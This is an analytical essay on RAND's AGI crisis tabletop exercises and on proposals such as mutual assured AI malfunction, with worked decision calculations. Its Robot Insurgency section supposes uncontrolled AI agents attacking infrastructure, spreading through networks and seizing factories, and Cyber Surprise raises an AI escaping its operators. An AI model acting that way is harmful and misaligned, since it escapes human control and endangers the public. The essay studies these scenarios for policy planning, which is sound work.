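Between 10 and 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies. Each player represents the interests of an office, such as the Treasury, but needn't imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players don't prepare beforehand. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

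In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on intelligence reports and public information, and the players ask questions. They work out what the crisis means for national security, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and the players repeat these steps. The facilitator then asks what they think of their first advice. Some runs end with backcasting, in which players start from the crisis and work backwards to what could have prevented it or limited the damage.

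Notetakers write down what players ask for and what the discussion implies they would need. RAND's analysts compare the notes from several runs and compile the lists of issues, capabilities and playbooks. An item on these lists may therefore be an analyst's inference rather than a player's request.

The exercises have no opposing team, and RAND writes both turns in advance, so the committee's first decision doesn't change what happens next. That makes them tabletop exercises, although RAND also calls them games. They are cheap enough to repeat with many different groups, which RAND considers important because nobody knows what expertise an AGI crisis would require.

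### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. It opens with a huge cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

A week later in the story, investigators conclude that AI agents that no one controls carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through networks around the world and have taken over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown. Smith and colleagues chose this culprit because a loss of control over AI could do enormous harm, though they say it is unclear how it would happen. The scenario is not evidence that a rogue AI would be the most likely suspect in a real attack.

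In the first turn, players in all four runs discussed who was responsible, because their advice depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
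| Uncontrolled AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Partner whose rapid help is needed |

These responses conflict, because the United States can't easily mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation on network security. Acting first and correcting the mistake later may not work. If American forces had mobilised over an attack China didn't commit, China might refuse to help once the real culprit was known. Wrongly trusting China would be dangerous too, because American officials might share details of their damaged networks with the government that had attacked them.

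A calculation with invented numbers shows when the committee should wait to learn who is responsible. Suppose the only suspects are China and a rogue AI, *p* is the probability that China did it, and responding to the wrong one loses 10 points. If the committee acts now, its expected loss is the smaller of 10*p* and 10(1 − *p*). Perfect attribution would remove that loss, so it is worth 5 points if *p* is 50 per cent but only 1 point if *p* is 10 per cent. If waiting a week for it adds 3 points of damage, the committee should wait only when *p* is between 30 and 70 per cent, and if waiting adds more than 5 points, it should act now whatever *p* is.

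Players in RAND's exercises said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Waiting is riskier when another attack may be coming. But for the same reason, a committee that thinks a rogue AI is more likely than China to be responsible should contact Beijing immediately.

Attribution mattered in these runs partly because of how RAND designed them. The scenario hid the attacker's identity and the organisers invited players to consider who was responsible, so it isn't surprising that players spent time on the question and asked for better ways to answer it. Their preferred responses were incompatible, which is more informative because they could have found one response that suited every suspect.

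### What players would do in every case

Players did find some actions worth taking whoever was responsible:

- strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military assets, including command and communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

It was much less clear how to carry these out. Players in every run doubted that the United States could shut down such machines on a large scale. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest ones but didn't know which those were. When deciding which infrastructure to protect or unplug, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Companies, some of them foreign, make and operate many of the machines, so the government would need their cooperation at short notice.

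Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, because an attacker who took over the software could ignore an electronic command. In two runs that included backcasting, players raised concerns about security and civil rights. Both concerns are serious, since an intruder or a government could misuse a switch that stops every delivery robot in a city.

An action that is right no matter who carried out the attack can also alarm a rival, as Aldor's hardening alarmed Brenn. No participant in RAND's exercises had the job of pointing out how Beijing might interpret sudden changes to American command systems. Telling Beijing the purpose of the measures would reduce the danger if the two governments had a channel they trusted.

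In the second turn, players in all four runs wanted officials to set up such a back channel before a crisis, for dealing with a rogue AI. It probably belongs on the no-regret list as well, because Washington would want China's help if terrorists were responsible, and the two governments would still need a way to keep the fighting from spreading if China were responsible.

Players in every run also wanted to counterattack the AI but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and at least some players in each run expected to need AI for cyber defence. Two groups disagreed about the public's role. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck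 equipment needed for recovery.

Only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, so officials would need a separate, secure way to communicate. Without one, they couldn't coordinate with companies or with Beijing. The number of groups that raised an issue is therefore a poor measure of its importance.

### Who the players were

Of the 50 players Smith and colleagues list, only seven were current or former principals (very senior officials). Another ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

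| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, whereas nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues don't compare the two groups, but they say that attribution, targeted shutdowns and cooperation with China came up in every run. Officials and analysts therefore shared these concerns, which makes it less likely that the concerns were peculiar to think tanks. This is still weak evidence of what a real committee would recommend, because RAND chose players partly for their interest in AI, and none of them had to live with the consequences of their decisions.

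### Two Moonshots

In Robot Insurgency, players who knew that a rogue AI was loose all wanted to work with China. Players were much more divided in the Two Moonshots scenario, where the danger from AI was still a prediction. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of that scenario. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it regards as AGI, and it asks for direct government support.

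Here the players knew who had acted but not whether the claims were true. China's timetable might have been unrealistic, and the company had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Players wanted the government to be able to judge such claims quickly. They also debated what was holding American companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

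Players disagreed mainly about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players who expected a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting benefit for whichever country reached AGI first, took more seriously the options that would help American AI but make the relationship with China less stable.

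Two advisers with the same goals can disagree about whether the United States should race China to AGI if they differ on how likely China is to gain a lasting advantage from getting it first. Suppose racing lowers the chance that China gets AGI first by 20 percentage points, and that getting it first would give China a lasting advantage with probability *q*. If that advantage would be a loss of 10 points for the United States, racing prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × *q* × 10, or 2*q* points. Suppose racing also raises the chance of a catastrophe, a loss of 100 points, by one percentage point. That adds an expected loss of 1 point, so racing is worthwhile only if *q* is above 50 per cent, and an adviser who puts *q* at 70 per cent should favour it while one who puts *q* at 30 per cent should oppose it. If racing instead raises the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, it adds an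 expected loss of 2 points, which equals the loss it prevents only if China's advantage is certain.

Evidence about how long a lead in AI lasts, or how much extra risk a race creates, could therefore change some minds. The scenario left the first-mover advantage unspecified, and players wanted the government to be able to assess it quickly. Their disagreement shows officials what to study, but it doesn't show which side was right.

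Players' beliefs about how much time they had also mattered, and those beliefs depended on how they defined AGI. If it means AI that matches people at every intellectual task, companies and armed forces might take years to put it to use, but if it means AI that can rapidly become superhuman, a government may have only weeks. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow, but they give officials a chance to discover that a company's claim is false.

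A short deadline also makes an entente harder to reach, since the two governments would have to agree on terms and on ways to check compliance. An adviser who fears AI might therefore support a race because there seems to be no time for anything else. In the AI Futures exercise, China's players had about nine months to arrange a deal and found that too little time. Predd and colleagues' exercise had no Chinese team, so its players couldn't find out whether an entente was possible.

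The contrast with Robot Insurgency suggests that American officials may agree on cooperating with China only when the danger is visible. This is only a hypothesis, because the scenarios and players differed in other ways. If it is correct, the best time to set up the back channel is before the danger is visible, when officials will disagree most about whether they need it.

### Patterns across the scenarios

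RAND's 2026 reports cover many more games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games, in which China exploits Americans' anger about AI, first with an information campaign and then with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. A report on loss of control covers 26 games in five scenarios, which do not include Robot Insurgency. RAND also reports on 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers another 26 games, on lost jobs and the power of AI companies.

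These numbers add up to 76, but the reports probably count some games more than once. The loss-of-control and economic reports both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, and their dates overlap from June 2025 to February 2026. The loss-of-control report also includes a scenario called European Energy, whose games may be among the 17 European ones. At least four of its 26 games must come from scenarios that the economic report leaves out, so the two reports could share up to 22 games and cover only 30 between them. Adding the seven Societal Warfare games gives 37, which is the minimum for all four reports if the European games are already included. The true number is between 37 and 76, and agreement between two of the reports may come from the same conversations.

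*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of another exercise, with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the Day After method with 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet members whose government had backed FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

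| Scenario | Runs | What players struggled to establish | What players or RAND's researchers called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Who carried out the attack | Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Whether claims about AGI were true and whether a lead would last | Better government knowledge of AI progress at home and abroad |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | Where protest ended and a foreign operation began | Faster attribution and sharing of information |
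| Viral Uplift | 10 | How much AI adds to biological threats | Biological surveillance and early warning |
| FlowGPT | 3 | Whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis | Agreed thresholds and independent evaluation of AI models |

In most of these scenarios, players couldn't choose a response with confidence because they didn't know what they were facing. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that players also never resolved the question of attribution in Cyber Surprise, a scenario about a Chinese AI system for cyber operations. The European officials spent time debating whether they faced a crisis when they could have been responding to it. An agreed threshold, such as a certain number of hospitals losing their computer systems, would shorten that debate, although an attacker who learned the threshold could try to stay just below it.

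Players also didn't want governments to depend on AI companies for information. This is one of the better-supported results, because it came up in different crises and among both American and European players. The European officials had only the developer's account of FlowGPT's risks, and the economic report recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced AI themselves. But in Robot Insurgency, many players thought a rapid analysis capability might require a partnership with the companies, since they employ many of the experts. A government probably needs both a partnership and enough staff of its own to notice when a company is wrong.

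The repeated demand for information also reflects the format, in which RAND gives players an incomplete briefing, asks what they need to know and records the answers under the same headings each time. Players have no budget, so they can ask for faster attribution, better cyber defences and backup systems without giving anything up. If the organisers limited each group to three items from its list, they would learn more about the group's priorities.

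Other results are players' opinions about people who weren't represented. Players in Societal Warfare thought hostile stories spread because their audiences already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the stories were convincing. That may be true, but nobody played the American public. A survey or an experiment with real readers would test this better. Players in nearly all of the economic games warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could cope. Their warning is a reason to study the capacity of those systems, but it is not an estimate of how many people would lose their jobs.

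Players in the economic games also faced a problem that more information would not solve, and they found no easy answer to it. Adopting AI quickly to keep pace with China could worsen unrest in the United States, while adopting it slowly could cause the country to lose economic and geopolitical ground. The Canadian workshop's bets on adoption conflicted in a similar way.

For the economic report, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine 26 sets of notes, then reviewed the results for accuracy and completeness. The tool made the notes easier to handle, but a summary built around common themes could leave out an unusual idea, such as the need for secure communications, which only one Robot Insurgency group noticed.

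### Whether the exercises test strategies

RAND says on its web page *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations, which it describes as tools to "test strategies". The games test whether a group can agree on a response in two hours and whether it knows enough to choose one, but not whether the response would work.

Suppose a group playing Robot Insurgency advised the president to mobilise against China. In the second turn, the players would learn that a rogue AI was responsible, but they would never face China's reaction to the mobilisation. When the facilitator asked them to reconsider their advice, they could judge it only with hindsight. Mobilising might have been reasonable on the evidence they had at the time, and another group might have advised restraint for bad reasons and turned out to be right.

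Smith and colleagues are more careful than the web page. They describe their report as an initial view and leave judgements about the best policies to later analysis, once each scenario has been run enough times. They also propose rerunning Robot Insurgency with new conditions, such as letting players attribute the attack quickly or assuming that the government has already invested in protecting infrastructure.

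Judging by RAND's published summaries, none of the 2026 reports compares how different policies performed. The Societal Warfare and economic reports recommend measures including joint attribution with allies, a clear lead agency for attacks that cross state lines, and emergency spending powers that take effect when job losses reach a certain level. These are sensible responses to problems that players raised, but the summaries give no results comparing groups that had these measures with groups that didn't. Shenk and colleagues come closest to a ranking, with biological surveillance and early warning as the highest-priority capability. That priority reflects what participants said they needed, and it doesn't show that a group with better surveillance would have handled the pandemic better.

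The reruns that Smith and colleagues propose could provide such a comparison if RAND randomly gave the new capability to some groups and withheld it from others. Perfect attribution would test little, because players who know the culprit can choose the matching response. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time would be more realistic. In the earlier calculation, with China and a rogue AI equally likely, that accuracy would cut the expected loss from 5 points to 2. However, players might treat the system's answer as certain, as teams in the nuclear command experiment did with a cyber weapon that would probably, but not certainly, work. The organisers could check this by recording how many groups in each condition recommended a hard-to-reverse military response.

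About 30 runs would be enough to detect a large difference, as with the proposed combination of the RAND and CSIS games. With 12 players per run, that would take 360 people and 720 hours of their time, about half of what Girven had already counted in 2025. Adding a live Chinese team of five to every run would raise the total to 510 people, but it would also show whether Beijing still wanted to cooperate after the Americans had mistakenly blamed it.

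## Games about attacking a rival's AI programme

The lack of a Chinese team in RAND's Day After exercises matters most when players advise an attack. A government that fears losing the race to AGI can work faster, look for a deal, or launch a preventive attack, damaging its rival's AI programme before it can produce AGI. Strategists have proposed two very different ways to keep the temptation to attack from causing a war. One relies on the threat of sabotage, and the other on making AI programmes hard to sabotage.

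### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Their central idea, quoted in Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that rivals would answer any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. They might covertly degrade a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) or physically damage the infrastructure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to act whether or not the rival can control its superintelligence, since either case would threaten their survival. Because every state would know this, none would dare to make such a bid.

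MAIM is partly a forecast. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney restates it as a prediction that great powers will forcibly stop a rival from racing to superintelligence, through cyberattacks on data centres or even strikes on computing and energy sites. A game can test some of this by giving players the chance to attack. MAIM is also a proposal for keeping the peace, which works only if the leading country holds back because it expects sabotage. A game can test this only if someone plays that country.

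Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, had already criticised the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and his later essay sums up their objections. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The leading country might also speed up, hoping to reach superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Both governments would watch each other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war.

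The objection about hundreds of targets is strongest against physical strikes, because spoiling one training run might require access to only one network. The objections about intelligence and thresholds also apply to covert sabotage, and they are the ones RAND's games can provide some evidence on.

### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled military capabilities. They say the strategy is meant to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI and leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, not to win the race or slow it down.

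The name comes from nuclear strategy, where "rideout" meant being resilient enough not to need to respond immediately to an incoming weapon. In a RAND podcast (2026), Mueller compares the policy to a longer-term change during the Cold War. In the 1950s many people feared a surprise attack, but by the late 1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive one, so their leaders had less reason to rush. Frelinger calls time "an asset" because a government that can survive a mistake doesn't have to treat each decision as a matter of life and death.

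Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is similar but puts more weight on reassurance. He proposes that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it doesn't fall far behind, and hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each being able to cripple the other's programme.

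Mazarr's argument depends heavily on progress being gradual. If superintelligence arrives through many small steps, and at different speeds in different fields, a government may never face a day when it must either attack or accept permanent defeat. He accepts that leaders who believed otherwise might still attack, but he sees little sign so far that American or Chinese leaders think this way.

Sarah Kreps, by contrast, worries about a long transition. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that Perry World House commissioned jointly with RAND, she argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of ambiguity before AGI, when governments are more likely to miscalculate. Faster development could therefore improve stability. Her argument and Frelinger's are partly compatible. Extra time helps governments that use it to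 protect their systems and learn what their rivals have, but it could do harm if they spend it guessing.

### Cyber Surprise

RAND ran its Cyber Surprise scenario six times in 2025, with its own analysts, outside experts and some former senior national security officials playing the president's advisers. In the scenario, according to the newsletter *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, American intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that can analyse code, write it and repair its weaknesses. As LING MAO comes online, the United States starts losing its long-standing access to Chinese networks, because China is fixing the flaws that American spies relied on.

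Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others disrupt Taiwan just before a major typhoon, which threatens its chip production and communications. The evidence points towards Beijing but is inconclusive. China might have ordered the attacks, its AI might have escaped its operators' control, or someone else might be exploiting the confusion.

Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, including sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting the remaining access before it disappeared. Some raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, so they saw a risky operation as better than doing nothing.

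To accept this argument, players had to believe that the loss of access was a sign of a wider Chinese advantage in cyber operations and that the advantage would last. They also had to believe that sabotage or theft could prevent it, and that the United States could do either only while it still had a way in. On these assumptions, each day of waiting would give the United States more information but fewer ways to act on it.

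A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that LING MAO is as dangerous as players fear. Sabotaging a dangerous system is worth 10 points to the United States, sabotaging a harmless one is worth nothing, and Chinese retaliation subtracts 3 points in either case. Attacking now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 3, or 3 points. If the government waits a month and learns whether the system is dangerous, it can avoid attacking a harmless one, but it may lose access in the meantime. If *k* is the probability that it keeps access, waiting is worth 0.6 × *k* × (10 − 3), or 4.2*k* points.

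A government that is sure to keep its access should therefore wait, because 4.2 is more than 3. If *k* falls below about 71 per cent, it should attack immediately. The two cases differ only in how long the opportunity will last, since the evidence about LING MAO and the government's fear of retaliation are the same in both.

Players also had good reasons for caution, although the newsletter doesn't report what the opponents of an attack argued. China might retaliate. Players lacked reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had progressed, so they couldn't tell whether China was ahead, or by how much. They never established who had carried out the attacks. Sabotaging LING MAO in response to a third party's attack would have been a serious mistake, and if the AI had escaped control, Washington might have needed Beijing's help to contain it. RAND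 evidently took loss of control seriously, since its *Infinite Potential* series includes Cyber Surprise in its report on that subject.

Better attribution would have removed only some of the pressure to act. Even if players had learned that China was innocent of the attacks, those who wanted to act because China was gaining a lasting advantage would still have had that reason. To change their minds, the government would have needed to know how good LING MAO was, how soon American systems could match it, or whether the United States could regain its access in some other way.

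The scenario also begins with China repairing weaknesses in its own software, which it could reasonably regard as defensive. Such repairs are ordinary good practice, and American officials in Robot Insurgency wanted to do much the same. But the repairs closed off American access, which helped persuade some players to consider sabotage. The cyberattacks came within the same week, so it isn't possible to say how many players would have recommended an attack if China had only repaired its software. RAND could find out by running some groups through a version without the cyberattacks.

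The newsletter's "many" and "several" don't show how common these views were across the six sessions. But players did propose sabotage in response to an AI system that was powerful in only one field. Mazarr expects uneven progress to calm governments because no advance would put one country ahead in everything, whereas these players seem to have thought that an advantage in cyber operations alone could justify an attack.

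### Breakwater

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about the possibility that the United States or China will launch a preventive attack on parts of the other's AI industry. The attacker might want to secure a lead or keep its rival from reaching AGI first, and it might use cyberattacks, military force or other means that go beyond normal peacetime behaviour.

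RAND designed Breakwater to explore three questions:

- under what conditions competitors might attack to slow a rival's progress
- how beliefs about the path and timing of AI development affect their strategy and their tolerance for risk
- what makes the competition more or less stable as it unfolds.

RAND had only begun to play the game when it published the paper in April 2026, and it describes what it learned from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

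The question about beliefs is probably the most useful for policy. Another RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, sets out a framework of the variables that create pressure for preventive military action. The newsletter Import AI quotes its finding that attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk is higher still if they expect rapid change and a durable first-mover advantage. Two Moonshots fits this pattern fairly well, since players who expected such an advantage were more willing to consider options that would destabilise relations with China.

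Designers can let players rely on their own beliefs about AI or tell them what to believe in a briefing. If the briefing tells every team that AGI will arrive in 18 months and decide the balance of power, any attacks will show how people behave when they accept those claims, but not how many real leaders accept them. Designers could give half the teams that briefing and tell the other half that progress will be slow and easy to copy. If only the teams with the alarming briefing attacked, the designers would have evidence that a government can reduce the risk of an attack by correcting exaggerated claims about AI.

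Import AI points out that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could encourage the beliefs that make an attack more likely, although it would seem crazy not to tell them. Games used to teach officials to take AGI seriously should probably also teach them how uncertain its timing and military value are.

### Sabotage in a mathematical model

Philip Root's game-theoretic model begins with the United States and China each choosing once between cooperation and sabotage. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Root finds that mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but that both countries choose sabotage. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists the American result first.

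| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| United States sabotages | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 5 from sabotage and 4 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 from sabotage and 0 from cooperation. Sabotage is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both countries sabotage and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both cooperated.

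In many games of this kind, repetition makes cooperation easier because each side can punish the other later. Suppose each country values the next round at a fraction *d* of the current one. If both cooperate, each gets 4 in every round. A country that sabotages gets 5 once and then 2 in every later round, because its rival retaliates. Cooperation pays if

4 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + 2*d* / (1 − *d*)

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/3. Even fairly impatient governments would meet that condition.

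Root nevertheless finds that repetition, "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make the rivalry worse. This could happen if, for example, an early success prevents the other side from ever retaliating. Let *h* be the probability that sabotage wins a lasting lead worth 5 in every later round. The condition for cooperation then becomes *d* × (1 − *h*) ≥ 1/3. If *d* is 0.9, cooperation breaks down once *h* is above about 63 per cent. If *h* is above 67 per cent, even very patient governments will choose sabotage. This puts into mathematical terms the fear that players expressed in Cyber Surprise.

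Shared risk can instead favour cooperation. Suppose each act of sabotage also takes *c* points from both countries, for example because frightened developers rush and skip safety tests. If *c* is 1.5, a country that expects its rival to cooperate gets 4 from cooperating and 3.5 from sabotage. If it expects sabotage, it gets −1.5 from cooperating and −1 from sabotage. Each country should therefore do what it expects the other to do, and should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. Reassurance could then change a country's choice, which it couldn't do in the original game because sabotage was always better. Once *c* is above 2, cooperation is better whatever the rival does.

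Defenders of MAIM could reply that sabotaging a dangerous project would reduce the shared risks in Root's model, making *c* negative and strengthening the case for an attack. That depends on whether the target's developers would slow down or become more reckless, which the model can't show. In a related mathematical model from RAND, governments instead decide whether to accelerate towards AGI, weighing the perceived benefits of getting there first against risks such as uncontrolled AI, misuse and war.

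Human players can add options that the modeller left out. In Cyber Surprise, some players considered acquiring the Chinese model, which would strengthen the United States without necessarily damaging China's programme. Players can also be wrong about which game they are in. The calculations above assume that each country knows what the other did in the last round, so it can punish sabotage and reward restraint. The players in Cyber Surprise couldn't identify their attacker, and a government in that position might punish a country that had cooperated. Wargames can't establish the real payoffs, but they can show which ones people assume when they are afraid and short of time.

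### The price of sabotage

Sabotage probably looks less risky in an exercise without a live opponent. A Cyber Surprise player who recommended it had to imagine how China would retaliate, and there was no Chinese team to retaliate more severely than the player imagined. In the calculation about LING MAO, if US access has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, the United States should attack immediately when retaliation would lose it 3 points. When retaliation would lose it 5 points, it should wait, because attacking is worth 1 point and waiting is worth 1.5. A player who modestly underestimates China's response could therefore recommend attacking when waiting is better.

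Sabotage wouldn't always look worse against a live opponent, since China's players might back down, as they did against the human committee in the George Mason game. Players also attack live opponents. In Intelligence Rising, teams that fell behind sometimes attacked the leader, and Axios reports that the designers have become more concerned about this. The Singapore Agreement game included nuclear strikes.

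In RAND's Societal Warfare games, players took the victim's side in attacks on AI infrastructure and struggled to respond in time because attribution was slow. They also thought that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate, and *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on the games, recommends investing in asymmetric ones. If real victims are as slow, an attacker who stays hidden could face few consequences. That would make MAIM's threat of sabotage more believable, but it would also tempt governments to sabotage a rival that wasn't seeking dominance.

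The games therefore give some support to MAIM as a forecast, because experienced people do consider sabotage when they think a rival is about to gain a lasting advantage. The games are much weaker evidence that MAIM would keep the peace. LING MAO already existed when Cyber Surprise began, and nobody played the Chinese leaders who had decided to build it, so the exercise couldn't show whether a threat of sabotage would have stopped them. Players' ignorance about LING MAO also supports the objection that governments won't know when to attack. If advanced AI can repair networks as quickly as the scenario assumes, it may also keep out the spies and saboteurs that covert enforcement depends on.

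Rideout looks better by comparison, but the games provide no direct evidence that it works, and Cyber Surprise shows a danger. Finished defences would make an attack less attractive. In the LING MAO calculation, if they reduced the value of successful sabotage from 10 points to 4, attacking immediately would be worth −0.6 points. But while a country is still building its defences, its rival can see that it is losing access, which lowers *k* and makes an immediate attack more tempting. The nuclear analogy has the same weakness, since the forces that made the late 1960s calmer took years to build.

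A government that adopts Rideout should therefore consider the order in which it hardens its systems and how its rival will interpret the work. It would be safer to start before either country seems close to a breakthrough, when the rival would see losing access to a network as an inconvenience rather than a reason to attack while it still can. Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack could help, although players who expected a decisive shift in power might not believe it.

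RAND could test this by reversing Cyber Surprise. American players would harden their own data centres and networks, and a live Chinese team would see its access disappear. Some Chinese teams would receive a promise that the United States wouldn't attack their AI programme, others a threat to sabotage any bid for dominance, and the rest no message. The organisers could then compare how often each group attacked and see whether the threatened teams slowed their programmes or hid them.

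## Why the games disagree and how far to trust them

Until someone runs Cyber Surprise in reverse, officials have to rely on existing games, whose results differ on how readily players escalate.

| Game | Players | Runs or teams | Live opponent | Treatment | Escalation | Policies compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA II-64 | Senior American officials | 1 run | Yes | None | Bombing of North Vietnam, plans to strike China | No |
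| CNAS chip game | 30 people from government, industry and civil society | 1 run | Yes | None | Coercion short of war | No |
| RAND's thinking machines | Teams for China and for the United States and its allies | 1 run | Yes | None | Missile attack on two fleets | No |
| CSIS | 29 security experts | 2 groups | Scripted | Knowledge of the rival's AI | Conventional strikes, harder in one group | No |
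| Drone losses | 28 people with military experience | 7 teams | No | Crew aboard or not | 3 teams recommended strikes | Indirectly |
| Nuclear command | 580 people, mostly American | 115 teams | No | Cyber weapon, weakness | About 8 of 97 teams used nuclear weapons in the second crisis | No |
| Stanford | 214 security experts | 48 teams | Scripted | AI accuracy, training, China's posture | Mostly aggressive responses, broadly defined | No |
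| George Mason | 9 people, and GPT-4 | 1 run each | Yes | Human or AI committee | China invaded islands only against GPT-4 | No |
| Intelligence Rising | Mostly people working on AI or training to | 43 runs | Yes | None | Races in almost every game, some attacks | No |
| AI Futures pair | About 12 people per run | 2 runs | Yes | Which government feared AI | Missiles hit data centres in one run | Partly |
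| Robot Insurgency | 50 people, mostly analysts | 4 runs | No | None | Players favoured force if China was to blame | No |
| Cyber Surprise | Analysts, experts, some former officials | 6 runs | No | None | Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures | No |

The most violent games mostly had live opponents, but CNAS's players also faced live opponents and stayed short of war. Games with live opponents also tend to last longer, which gives a crisis more time to get worse.

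### What could explain the differences

Not knowing who is responsible for an attack seems to affect whom players want to hit more than how hard they want to hit them. In SIGMA II and in RAND's game on thinking machines, everyone knew who the enemy was, and both crises escalated out of control. In Robot Insurgency, players didn't know who the attacker was, and they prepared a different response for each suspect. Uncertainty about what an opponent means by a move, or whether another attack is coming, looks more dangerous.

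The players' stated objectives probably matter more. League and Dawson's AI players used nuclear weapons only after one side received an explicit goal, and there is now some evidence from human players too. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 runs of SIGNAL, an online wargame in which three people compete over five rounds for the highest score. Players score by building towns and bases, gathering resources and keeping their territory. Two of the three have nuclear weapons. Fixed rules decide every result, without an umpire.

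The regression results imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of SIGNAL games. In the nuclear command experiment, only about 8 per cent of teams did so in the second crisis. Part of the gap arises because SIGNAL's players had up to five chances. But 73 per cent over five rounds is equivalent to about 23 per cent per round, almost three times the rate in the nuclear command experiment.

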